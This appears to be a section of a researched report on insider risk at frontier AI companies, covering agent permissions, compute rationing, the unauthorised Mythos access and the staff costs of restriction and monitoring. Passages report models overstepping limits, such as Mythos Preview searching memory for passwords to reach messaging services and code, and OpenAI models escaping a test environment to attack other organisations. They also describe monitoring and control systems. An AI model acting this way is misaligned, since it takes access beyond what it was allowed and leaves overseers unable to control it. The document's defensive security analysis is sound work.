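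Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, would limit access to a model that Meta considers high-risk to a core research team. If Meta judged the risk critical, it would stop development and give only a small number of experts access. Both frameworks describe what a company intends to do when a model reaches a risk threshold, so they are weak evidence of how many people have access to its models today.

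### Agents that inherit a person's permissions

An agent usually acts with the permissions of the person who started it. If each of the 470 researchers at the imaginary company runs 60 agents, the research tier determines what 28,200 agents may access.

*Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how inherited permissions helped security researchers from the start-up Hacktron break into OpenAI in July 2026. They took over an employee's account that the employee had connected to a coding agent. Through that connection, they were able to propose a change in a large repository that holds code for many of the company's projects. They stopped there without reading the code and reported the problem to OpenAI, which confirmed the fix about 14 hours later. A malicious employee would not have needed to take over the account, because they would already have had it.

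Security specialists recommend giving each agent its own identity, with a credential that soon expires. The log can then show whether Maya opened a file herself or one of her agents did, and the company can stop one agent without locking her out. The agent also needs fewer rights than she has. A simple rule is:

agent's permissions = what its user may do ∩ what its task requires

An agent may take an action only if the employee who started it may take that action and the task requires it. If an employee named Maya may read 40 projects and change three, an agent she starts to summarise one project's test results may read only that project and change nothing. This limit inconveniences her little, because she can start another agent with different permissions when she needs one.

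The rule is harder to apply when a company keeps most of its code in one place. Plumb explains that GitHub, a service for storing code, gives software permissions that apply to a whole repository. A company can require approval before anyone changes a particular folder, but it can't hide that folder from an agent that may read the rest, so it has to move secret code into a separate repository.

Agents also make some protections designed for people harder to apply. At SL2, RAND recommends that staff use a physical security key for every sensitive action, or at least if about a minute has passed since they last used it. An agent can't touch a key, so unless the company exempts agents from this rule, someone has to be present for the sensitive parts of their work, even overnight. But an exemption would let an insider avoid the rule by using an agent.

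Giving an agent its own identity creates a risk when many employees share it. If a company lets its AI office assistant read every document so that it can answer anyone's questions, a junior employee could learn from it what they couldn't open themselves. To prevent this, the assistant has to check the permissions of whoever is asking. A court filing cited by AsiaOne alleges that Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room, used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. It isn't clear from the allegation whether he could have opened these documents without the tool, but an engineer would rarely need them.

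Narrow permissions also fail if an agent can find a more powerful credential. *Claude Mythos Preview* describes episodes in which the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and similar secrets, and in some cases gained access to messaging services and stored code. Anthropic does not let Mythos Preview manage access controls, but acknowledges that it can't rely on limited permissions alone to rule out serious harm. An insider could benefit from an agent's excessive persistence without asking for it.

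Even a careful company can leave some agents unmonitored and unrestricted. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment, lists an instance in which such agents had access to sensitive resources.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, a small group began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced that only selected partners would get it. They belonged to a private chat channel whose members collect information about unreleased models. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, together with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up. They guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses.

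The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and its source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. The group still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the contractor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the incident to a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the contractor's controls.

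Anthropic's August risk report gives more detail about what is probably the same incident. The Next Web reports that, after an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. They used the models outside their assigned work. They could reach the models this way for several weeks, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

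Anthropic removed access quickly, in 90 minutes, but it learned of the problem from someone outside the company. A secret web address is also a poor access control. If the contractor's credential had worked only for the models in that person's assignment, guessing the address would not have given access to any other model.

The partner programme carried a similar risk. Anthropic had shared the model with 11 named partners and around 40 other organisations, each of which chose who among its own people got access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a security executive who thought that thousands of people probably had access across these companies, and that a leak "was bound to happen". If each person independently has the 0.1% chance of betrayal assumed earlier, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 people would betray Anthropic's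 trust.

### Years of warnings at OpenAI

The former OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters were mostly worried about ideas and code. According to AsiaOne, five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised their concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board, and that some came to believe management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily.

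Their main example was the repository that held most of OpenAI's code. Anyone who could read it could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Its size and complexity may once have discouraged people from searching it, but AI agents have removed that obstacle. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and in Slack, though the company and one of the five people said it had since restricted access to sensitive work.

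OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. A spokesperson said its recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job". The company added that the shared repository does not contain all of its code, its model weights or other critical details of its models.

These accounts can be reconciled because OpenAI's 2024 document describes strict approval for access to weights, while the employees complained about research information, which many more people need. A company can guard its weights well and still let most of its technical staff read most of its ideas. The five people are anonymous and may hold grudges, but in the reply Reuters reported, OpenAI did not dispute that the shared repository was widely readable.

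OpenAI's managers had a reason to tolerate this, since restrictions slow research. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a similar choice about testing new models. Two employees warned executives about security months before OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked other organisations. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

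According to one of Reuters' sources, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive at OpenAI, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. In November OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside firm would work with its own teams to test its defences. Splitting up a repository will limit what new employees can read, but current and former staff will still know what they have already learned from it.

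## How compute is rationed

An employee with permission to use a company's strongest model can ask it one question or have it run a thousand agents all night. The same permission allows both, so a company that wants to limit how much work one person can have the model do also needs to ration compute.

Restricting a model does little to restrict compute, as OpenAI found in August 2026. On 7 August it confined Astra, a then unreleased model, to more secure research environments because preliminary evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on how its researchers use agents, the chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning (a kind of training by trial and error) fell by 59% over the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply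 that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the reinforcement learning chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%. An insider who lost access to the strongest model could likewise switch to the second strongest.

### Converting compute into labour

An agent that runs day and night works for 24 hours, or three eight-hour working days. At one person's pace, a quota of 1,000 agents therefore gives 3,000 working days every day, and a quota of 20 gives 60. More generally:

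working days per day = agents × (hours run ÷ 8) × speed relative to a person × share of the work that is usable

| Agents running day and night | Quota of 1,000 | Quota of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One person's pace, all work usable | 3,000 | 60 |
| Five times as fast, all work usable | 15,000 | 300 |
| Half as fast, all work usable | 1,500 | 30 |
| One person's pace, half the work usable | 1,500 | 30 |
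| Five times as fast, a tenth of the work usable | 1,500 | 30 |

An insider capped at 20 agents still gets 60 working days of labour every day, or 21,900 a year, which is about as much as 100 people do. That is a fiftieth of what a cap of 1,000 agents would allow, but far more than a lone employee could do before automation.

Unreliable agents fail most often on long projects. If a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole project succeeds only 35% of the time. An insider who can tell whether an attempt worked can keep trying, and will need about three attempts on average, so a larger compute quota partly makes up for worse agents unless the first failure sets off an alarm.

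Somebody also has to steer the agents. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If each working day of agent labour needs five minutes of attention, someone who steers for eight hours a day can supervise 96 agent working days in that time. That is enough to use the whole quota of 20 but only about a tenth of the quota of 1,000. At present, an insider may therefore run out of attention before running out of compute. As agents need less steering, the quota becomes the main limit.

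Actual use was still modest in mid-August, when OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* gives a higher figure of 5.7. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the 3.1 into 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, and notes that this measures how long agents ran, which may differ a lot from how much they achieved.

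The median researcher used over $600 of model time a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. A $7,000 cap for everyone would restrict the heaviest users but still let a typical researcher increase their use more than tenfold. A better rule would set each person's cap somewhat above their own recent use and raise it on request.

An insider who wants to develop a better training method in secret needs chips to test it on as well as agents, and OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. A quota on experiments may limit that kind of project before a quota on agents does. Searching for software flaws takes few experiments, so the limit on agents matters more there. Neither quota does much to stop someone from copying the weights or changing one important line of code.

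### How a cluster is shared

AI companies run their experiments on clusters, large groups of connected chips that many teams share. A program called a scheduler decides which job runs on which chips, and when. Typically, managers give each project a budget of chip-hours for a month or a quarter. A researcher who submits a job states how many chips it needs, for how long, and which project's budget it should count against. If the budget covers the job, the scheduler puts it in a queue, where urgent jobs go first and may interrupt others. Very large jobs wait for a manager's approval. The scheduler also records who ran each job.

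OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it manages research jobs with Kubernetes, a widely used system for distributing programs across machines. Rules check each job's privileges and network access before it starts, and a company could check the user's quota at the same point. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a newer system that tracks every research job running a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

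A company could tie each part of this arrangement to trust levels:

| Part of the system | Possible link to trust level |
|---|---|
| Project budget | A cap for each person within the project's budget |
| Priority queue | Only thoroughly vetted staff may interrupt other people's jobs |
| Approval of large jobs | Two-person approval above a threshold that rises with trust |
| Records of use | Closer review for people with larger quotas |

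One person can easily exceed their share of compute if the scheduler checks only the team's total. Suppose a team of 30 shares a budget of 600 agents, or 20 each. One member could run all 600 during the 16 hours when colleagues are away and get 1,200 eight-hour days of labour, compared with the 60 that their own share would give in a full 24 hours. The record may show only the team's account, not the person who ran the jobs. The company therefore needs to charge every job to a person, including jobs that agents start.

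Thresholds have a similar weakness. If only jobs above 1,000 chips need approval, someone can submit 20 jobs of 100 chips without approval, so the threshold should apply to the combined size of all the jobs a person runs within a certain period.

A scheduler also relies on the user's description of a job. It can count the chips a job uses, but a job labelled "evaluation" could be testing a model or searching for flaws in a bank's software. The company could have a model compare the code with the label, or have people review a random sample of jobs. If reviewers check 2% of jobs, there is a 64% chance that they will check at least one of an insider's 50 mislabelled jobs. They would still have to recognise that the label was false, which is harder when it is plausible.

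In a large cluster, a dangerous amount of compute can be too small to notice. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each able to serve ten agents. An insider who takes 0.1% of them gets 100 chips, enough to run 1,000 agents. Running around the clock, those agents would do 3,000 eight-hour days of work every day. If total use normally varies by 2,000 chips from day to day, nobody would notice the extra 100 in the total. They would stand out in the record of a person who normally uses 20 chips, unless that person increased their use slowly or spread the jobs over several accounts.

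In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoin worth at most $10,000. Staff at an AI company can run something more valuable, the company's unreleased models. They can rent chips elsewhere but not those models, so a quota adds most to security when it limits use of the models.

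### Rationing for cost and rationing for security

Most public evidence about how AI companies ration compute is about cost. Press reports collected by the research group Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on running models, and $1 billion on research compute (spread over several years). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has complained that demand for products such as image generation makes it hard to invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Fortune (2026) reports that established laboratories often say they lack the capacity for speculative research.

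When compute is scarce, managers decide which projects get it. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). The disputes it describes are about which research is most promising, not whether a colleague might misuse the chips.

Compute quotas designed to save money can be a poor safeguard against insiders. Google's engineers wrote in 2015 that every user of Borg, the company's cluster manager, had an unlimited quota at the lowest priority. This makes financial sense because a job that runs only on idle chips adds little cost beyond electricity. But it is also a security loophole, since an insider may be willing to wait until chips are idle.

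Rationing compute to control costs also tends to give the most to the people whose work looks most valuable. Delaney and colleagues list compute budgets and salaries as ways to estimate how researchers' performance varies. The most productive researchers aren't necessarily the most trustworthy, so a company that gives someone a very large quota for good scientific reasons should also vet them more thoroughly.

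There is less evidence that companies ration compute for security. Delaney and colleagues include rate limits among the safeguards against insiders that companies should report to regulators. They also class compute allocation as a high-stakes decision and want to know how far AI is involved in it, which is reasonable because an insider might find an AI allocator easier to mislead than a manager. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra rationed compute for security, but the published rules depended on the model and the type of job, and included nothing about how far the company trusted the person running it.

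### Compute promised to safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to its new Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen sources who said that the team never got close to that amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. The team published some research, though one source said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Both of its leaders resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after the resignations.

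OpenAI had never settled how to measure the 20%. One source told Kahn that the team didn't know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute at the end. The promise also covered only compute secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI added more. If a company spread such a promise evenly, at 5% of the original amount per year, while its total compute doubled annually, it could keep the promise and still give the team only about 0.6% of its total compute in the fourth year.

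Tech Brew cites a New Yorker report that the team received about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI told US senators that it was still upholding the commitment, which it now described as covering AI safety in general. Both accounts could be true if other teams' work counted towards the total. Outsiders can't check this without knowing what OpenAI classes as safety work.

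OpenAI has given safety work higher priority for compute since July 2026. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the compute for Astra-class reinforcement learning went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. Many Astra jobs then had to wait until OpenAI could move them to better-protected environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that safety and alignment jobs would move first, but this priority doesn't guarantee them any particular share of compute.

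In the same document, OpenAI estimates that its monitoring needs 20% as much compute as the inference (the running of models) that it monitors. This figure is different from the 20% promised in 2023. The document doesn't give the monitored compute as a share of OpenAI's total, but if it were half, monitoring would use 10% of the total. Most of the monitoring compute goes to watching current models, while the Superalignment team had wanted the promised compute for research on controlling future ones.

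A manager who controls compute can stop safety research by refusing a team's request for chips and blaming the budget. This is easier to hide than tampering with an experiment. A company could make such refusals easier to spot by showing all its staff how much compute each safety team requested and received.

### Room for unplanned research

Quotas may also stifle unplanned research. Researchers often can't predict which ideas will work, and whoever allocates compute tends to favour teams that already have results. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI researchers working outside language models often had their requests refused, or got too little compute to validate their ideas. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, wanted to work on models that keep learning after training. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his appeals for more compute and staff. He left in January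 2026 after seven years. A new employee with an unfashionable idea would presumably have been even less likely to get compute.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and included hundreds of "bottom-up projects". Both sides could be right if most of those projects are small. These complaints arose when compute was rationed because of its cost, and security quotas would add another approval for researchers to seek.

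A company can avoid much of this by leaving small experiments open to everyone. If 1,000 researchers may each use 20 chips without asking, and a quarter of them do so at a time, they take up 5% of a 100,000-chip cluster. But the allowance shouldn't extend to the strongest internal models. At ten agents per chip, 20 chips would give each researcher 200 agents, which could work the equivalent of 600 eight-hour days every 24 hours. Public models need no such restriction on security grounds, because an insider can use them at home.

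Open access to small experiments doesn't help with ideas that work only at a large scale. For those, a company could reserve some compute for people without a track record and let someone outside the established teams choose among their proposals. It could grant this compute for two weeks at a time, which is long enough to learn something and limits the harm from a bad choice.

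## What restriction costs staff, and how it can raise the risk

Most people whose access a company restricts have done nothing wrong and never will. If each employee has a 0.1% chance of betraying the company, as assumed earlier, then moving 800 people to a lower tier restricts about 799 who would have stayed loyal anyway. These loyal employees bear nearly all the burden of the restriction. Some may come to resent it, and resentful employees are more likely to turn against their employer.

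### What staff lose

An AI researcher who loses access to the strongest internal model may lose the work they joined the company to do. Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI suggests that some researchers will quit if they can't do that work. His dispute was about research priorities, but someone who lost access because of a vetting result would probably take it more personally.

Restricted staff may also suffer in performance reviews. They produce less with weaker tools, and a manager who compares everyone's output could mistake this for a lack of ability. Colleagues will usually find out who has less access, because that person can't open a shared file or has to leave a meeting. If they don't know the reason, which might be a parent in Tehran, they may imagine something worse.

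The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that secrecy rules at OpenAI had made it harder for some staff to work across teams. Staff developing the o1 model, for example, had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI around that time, wrote that he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on.

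Neither account covers families in much detail. Psychologists led by Michael Slepian found in 2017 that secrets trouble people mostly when they think about them unprompted, and less when they have to hide them in conversation. They studied personal secrets such as infidelity, so the finding may not apply to secrets at work. But a researcher who is worried about a dangerous model and can't mention it at home seems likely to have a similar experience.

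In ordinary workplaces, electronic monitoring is associated with slightly lower job satisfaction and slightly more stress. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 independent samples of workers and found correlations of −0.10 with satisfaction and 0.11 with stress, and almost none with performance. Most of this research concerns employers who want more output, while an AI company would be looking for thieves and saboteurs, a purpose staff may accept more readily. But a company that reads what researchers type to their agents sees their half-formed ideas and mistakes, which is more intrusive than counting keystrokes.

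Heavy monitoring may also deter applicants. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes research in which people were less willing to accept a job at a company with a lot of monitoring and thought the company less ethical. The usual justifications for monitoring didn't improve their opinion of the company's ethics.

The best evidence on how restriction affects medical care comes from the military, government and aviation. The US government asks clearance applicants about certain mental health conditions, though these almost never decide the outcome. Of about 5.4 million clearance decisions between 2012 and 2020, only around 60 were refusals or revocations for psychological reasons alone. But people may avoid treatment because they fear the consequences, even when those are unlikely. In a 2004 study of US soldiers and marines, about half of those who showed signs of a mental disorder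 thought treatment would harm their careers. When William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 American pilots in 2022, 56% said they had avoided medical care in some way because they feared losing their permission to fly.

An AI company that asked its researchers about their health could likewise discourage them from seeing a doctor. This would be bad for security as well as for the researchers, because a researcher who hides depression or heavy drinking gets no help with it.

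The fear of being replaced is better documented at AI companies. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Most said Claude made them more productive, but some worried about losing their technical skills or becoming irrelevant, and one felt they were coming to work each day to put themselves out of a job. Claude has since taken over much more of the company's work. An employee who already expects AI to replace them may see a lower access tier as the first step towards dismissal.

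### How employees become insiders

Martin and Mercer found that most known insiders turned after joining, which raises the question of what happened to them in between. The best-known answer comes from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University. Their *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of insider sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002, found in news archives, court databases and Secret Service files. For each case, the researchers used investigators' records and interviews to try to answer several hundred questions, working backwards from the damage to when the insider first had the idea.

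An event or series of events triggered the sabotage in 92% of cases. The triggers included job loss (47%), disputes with a current or former employer (20%), and demotions or transfers (13%). Of the insiders, 85% held a grievance before the attack, nearly always about work, and 84% acted at least partly out of revenge.

In one case, a system administrator who had built a defence manufacturer's network by himself was angry that his role had shrunk. He moved the company's essential software onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for abusing his co-workers, a program he had hidden on the server deleted the software. The deletion caused more than $10 million in damage, and the company laid off about 80 people.

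These figures can't show how much a grievance raises the risk. Keeney and colleagues left out insiders who mainly wanted money or information, so it is unsurprising that most of the rest wanted revenge. They also had no comparison group of loyal employees, many of whom have grievances too.

The missing comparison matters a great deal for demotions and transfers, the events most like a move to a lower access tier. They triggered 13% of the sabotage, but nobody recorded what share of all staff at these organisations had recently gone through one. If 2% had, those people were about seven times as likely as their colleagues to commit sabotage, but if 10% had, they were only 1.3 times as likely.

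Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe four things that tend to accumulate, roughly in order, before an insider acts. The person has a vulnerability, such as a drinking problem or a history of breaking rules. They come under stress, perhaps from debt or a bad performance review. They start to behave in worrying ways, such as arguing with colleagues or ignoring security rules. The organisation then responds badly, either by doing nothing or by being so heavy-handed that it makes matters worse.

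Shaw and Sellers cite an unpublished analysis in which 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before first contacting a foreign government, and 92% had one before handing over secrets. Those experiences included poor reviews and stressful working conditions, which many loyal employees also go through.

Their examples of bad responses suggest that an employer can be too harsh or too lenient. A chief information officer hacked his former company several years after it dismissed him for spying on executives' messages. He said that security staff had humiliated him during the dismissal, though he had an obvious reason to blame someone else. The US Army made the opposite mistake with Chelsea Manning, who gave a huge number of classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010. After she had a violent episode and was demoted, the Army took away her weapon but not her access to secret information.

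Shaw and Sellers attribute more than 80% of sabotage against critical infrastructure systems to dismissed employees, but that figure is probably wrong. In Keeney and colleagues' sample, 59% of the saboteurs were former staff or contractors, and employers had fired or laid off 55% of those, or about a third of all the saboteurs. Dismissal is still a dangerous moment, but a company that watched only the people it had dismissed would miss most saboteurs.

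Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that nobody has shown such factors can predict who will cause harm. Only a small minority of people with the vulnerabilities they list ever cause harm, and good management can lead someone away from an attack even after several warning signs.

CERT later studied whether employers could prevent the grievances. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) focused on perceived organisational support, which is how far employees believe their organisation values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. They first used public records to rate three disgruntled insiders. All three felt unsupported by their organisation, while only two had lost interest in their work and only one got on badly with colleagues.

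Moore and colleagues then asked insider threat specialists how strongly staff at their own organisations felt supported, and how often those staff used computers to commit theft or sabotage. A one-point increase in support, on a five-point scale, was associated with a drop of about one point in misbehaviour (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71). The drop was about a third of a point for fairness alone.

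The survey is weak evidence. Only 23 of the roughly 90 organisations in the group gave usable answers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017). One person at each organisation estimated both how well it supported staff and how often staff misbehaved, so anyone who disliked their employer might have rated it badly on both. Frequent misbehaviour may also lead managers to treat staff with suspicion, in which case the lack of support would be a result of the misbehaviour.

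### Experiments on monitoring

Experiments can test whether monitoring causes people to behave worse, but their results conflict. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) gave 200 American employees a series of tasks and told half of them that they would be monitored electronically. All of them then had a chance to cheat, and the monitored half cheated more. The monitored employees also tended to hold whoever oversaw the surveillance, rather than themselves, responsible for their behaviour. The effect was weaker among people who felt fairly treated. The researchers influenced this feeling by varying how respectful the administrator was and whether participants received the cash they had been promised.

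*Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) reports the opposite result. The researchers hired freelancers online to enter information into websites and offered them bonuses for telephoning the websites' owners. The researchers secretly ran the websites and the phone numbers, so they knew who had skipped work or claimed a bonus dishonestly. Warning workers that someone might check their work reduced misconduct. A message about the employer's ethical or social values also reduced it, but had very little effect on workers who had also received the warning. Those workers felt less trusted, which may explain why the message had so little effect on them.

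The freelancers had no long relationship with their employer to damage, and they could lose money if they were caught. Researchers at an AI company also have a lot to lose, but they work there for years, and many joined because they believed in its mission. If the warning also cancels the effect of shared values among them, monitoring could do more harm to an AI company than to an employer of freelancers.

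Across many studies, Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was associated with slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or mistreating colleagues. The average correlation was 0.09. If a company monitored half its staff and one in ten employees misbehaved, that correlation would mean that 12.7% of monitored staff misbehaved, 1.7 times the 7.3% rate among the others. Part of the correlation may arise because employers monitor people they already distrust.

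All of these studies measure minor misconduct. Someone who takes a longer break because they feel insulted may be no more willing than before to steal a model and risk prison. Security monitoring can also catch a thief it failed to deter, a benefit the studies don't measure.

### When resentment cancels the gain

How much resentment a company can afford depends on how much harm a restriction prevents. Take a company with 1,000 staff, each with a 0.1% chance of betraying it during some period. Using the expected-loss formula from earlier, with one unit as the harm an unrestricted insider can do, the company expects to lose 1,000 × 0.001 × 1, or 1 unit. It then moves 800 people to a tier where they can do only a fifth as much harm. If nobody minds, the expected loss becomes

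200 × 0.001 × 1 + 800 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.36

The table shows what happens if the 800 do mind.

| Chance that each of the 800 betrays the company | Expected number of betrayals | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, before the restriction | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| 0.2% | 1.8 | 0.52 |
| 0.3% | 2.6 | 0.68 |
| 0.5% | 4.2 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 8.2 | 1.80 |

The whole gain disappears when their chance of betrayal reaches 0.5%, five times the starting level. The company would then have over four times as many betrayals as before, each doing less damage on average. In general, a restriction breaks even when

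increase in the chance of betrayal = 1 ÷ share of harm still possible

A rule that halves the harm people can do breaks even if it also doubles the chance that they will betray the company. If a rule irritates everyone and prevents only a tenth of the harm, raising that chance by about 11% is enough to cancel the benefit. Companies should therefore be most suspicious of minor restrictions that apply to everybody, such as extra forms for every routine request.

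A simulation by Moore and colleagues gives some idea of how large a fivefold increase across 800 people is. The simulated organisation has about 1,000 staff, of whom about 150 are disgruntled. Each year 0.2% of the disgruntled staff attack it, which produces about six incidents in 20 years. Only disgruntled people attack in this model, so for a group's risk to rise fivefold, the disgruntled share would have to rise from 15% to 75%, and a restriction would have to be very badly handled to do that.

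However, the simulation's attack rate was an assumption, and real people don't divide into disgruntled and content. Resentment would also be uneven. If only 80 of the 800 resented the change and the rest felt as before, those 80 would each need a 4.1% chance of betrayal, 41 times the starting level, to cancel the benefit. Restriction would probably at most double the average chance of betrayal, so the company would keep at least three quarters of the benefit.

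The morale of the 200 people who keep full access matters too, because they could undo the benefit much more easily than the 800 whose access is restricted. If the 800 didn't mind the restriction, but the 200 became 4.2 times as likely to betray the company, the expected loss would again be 1 unit. The 200 might resent the heavy monitoring that comes with their access, or the way the company treated their friends.

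The calculation also depends on the limits working from the first day. If the company announces the change and then takes a month to update its permissions, 800 people will have a new grievance during that month and still have all their access. In 26% of the CERT sabotage cases, insiders were able to attack after leaving because the employer had never disabled their access.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

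The leading AI companies have far too few employees to test these remedies directly on insider incidents. A researcher would need about 47,000 employees with a policy and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the policy halves a 0.1% rate of betrayal. The evidence therefore has to come from more common problems, such as petty theft and lawsuits.

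Explaining a decision properly has some of the best evidence behind it. In a study published in 1990, the psychologist Jerald Greenberg followed three factories owned by one company, two of which cut pay by 15% for ten weeks. An executive explained the reasons at length and expressed regret at one of these, while staff at the other got a short explanation with little sympathy. Theft rose at both, but much more at the factory given the short explanation. With only three factories, other differences between them could have contributed, but respectful treatment also made monitored people cheat less in Thiel and colleagues' experiment.

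For an AI company, this means publishing the criteria for each access tier before applying them, and telling anyone refused access which criterion they failed. Ravid, White and colleagues similarly found, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, that workers have better attitudes when employers monitor them more openly and less invasively. Clear criteria can weaken security by showing an insider what to hide, but a company can publish that large undisclosed debts matter without revealing which pattern of file downloads triggers an alert.

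Appeals give employees an outlet for grievances. CERT and the Secret Service recommended formal grievance procedures for this reason, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2005), though they based the recommendation on the sabotage cases and did not test it. Vetting's many mistakes are a better reason to allow appeals. In the earlier example, a fairly good test flagged 254 people, of whom 250 were innocent. The US government gives people who lose a clearance written reasons and a chance to respond. A company could do the same, and have someone who took no part in the original decision hear the appeal. If the evidence came from an intelligence agency, the company might not be able to tell the employee much.

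Protecting pay mainly avoids creating a second grievance, and probably won't make staff more loyal. *Motivating the Insider to Protect Organizational Information Assets* found that job satisfaction and management support influenced employees' motivation to protect their organisation's information, while financial incentives and sanctions did not. The study measured what people said about their motivation, and they may act differently. Still, much of a researcher's pay at an AI company can be in shares that they receive only if they stay for several years. If they could lose those shares by admitting to a debt or a threat from abroad, they have a strong reason to keep quiet. A company that wants to hear about such problems should promise that a change of access tier won't affect pay or shares already granted.

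The evidence for providing meaningful work at every tier is weaker. Two of Moore and colleagues' three insiders had lost interest in their jobs, but three cases are too few to establish anything. The company has other good reasons to provide such work, since it is paying these people. Researchers without access to the strongest model can study public ones, develop new methods at small scale, or try to reproduce results from the restricted projects if the company shares enough detail. These options won't fully satisfy someone who wants to work on the most capable system, and it is better to tell them so than to invent a project.

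Those people may leave, and former staff committed more than half of the sabotage in the CERT sample. How a company treats departing staff seems to matter. In a 2000 study of 996 people who had recently lost their jobs, Allan Lind and colleagues found that about 17% of those who felt very unfairly treated brought a legal claim, compared with about 1% of those who felt the process was fair. People with a strong claim may also have had better reasons to feel mistreated, and suing an employer is legitimate and has little in common with sabotage. But severance pay, help finding a new job and a polite final meeting cost little, and the company can still close the person's accounts the same day.

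Confidential medical care is worth providing even though nobody knows how much it reduces insider risk. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* lists employee assistance, flexible work, fair pay and constructive supervision as practices that could reduce disgruntlement. Care can help only if staff believe that the people who decide their access won't see the records. A company could pay an outside clinic that reports only the total number of visits, unless someone's life is in immediate danger. The company would miss some warning signs this way, but it would probably miss more if it asked to see everything, because staff might avoid care just as many pilots avoid doctors who can ground them.

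### Roles that need strict limits anyway

Some access is too dangerous for morale to matter. If a single theft of model weights could give a hostile state the company's best model, the company shouldn't let an engineer copy the weights just because a refusal would upset the engineer. The break-even formula shows that when a restriction removes nearly all of the harm someone could do, no realistic amount of resentment can cancel the benefit.

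Strict access limits can make staff safer. A criminal or an intelligence service has little reason to threaten a researcher's family over files the researcher can't reach, as long as outsiders know about the limit.

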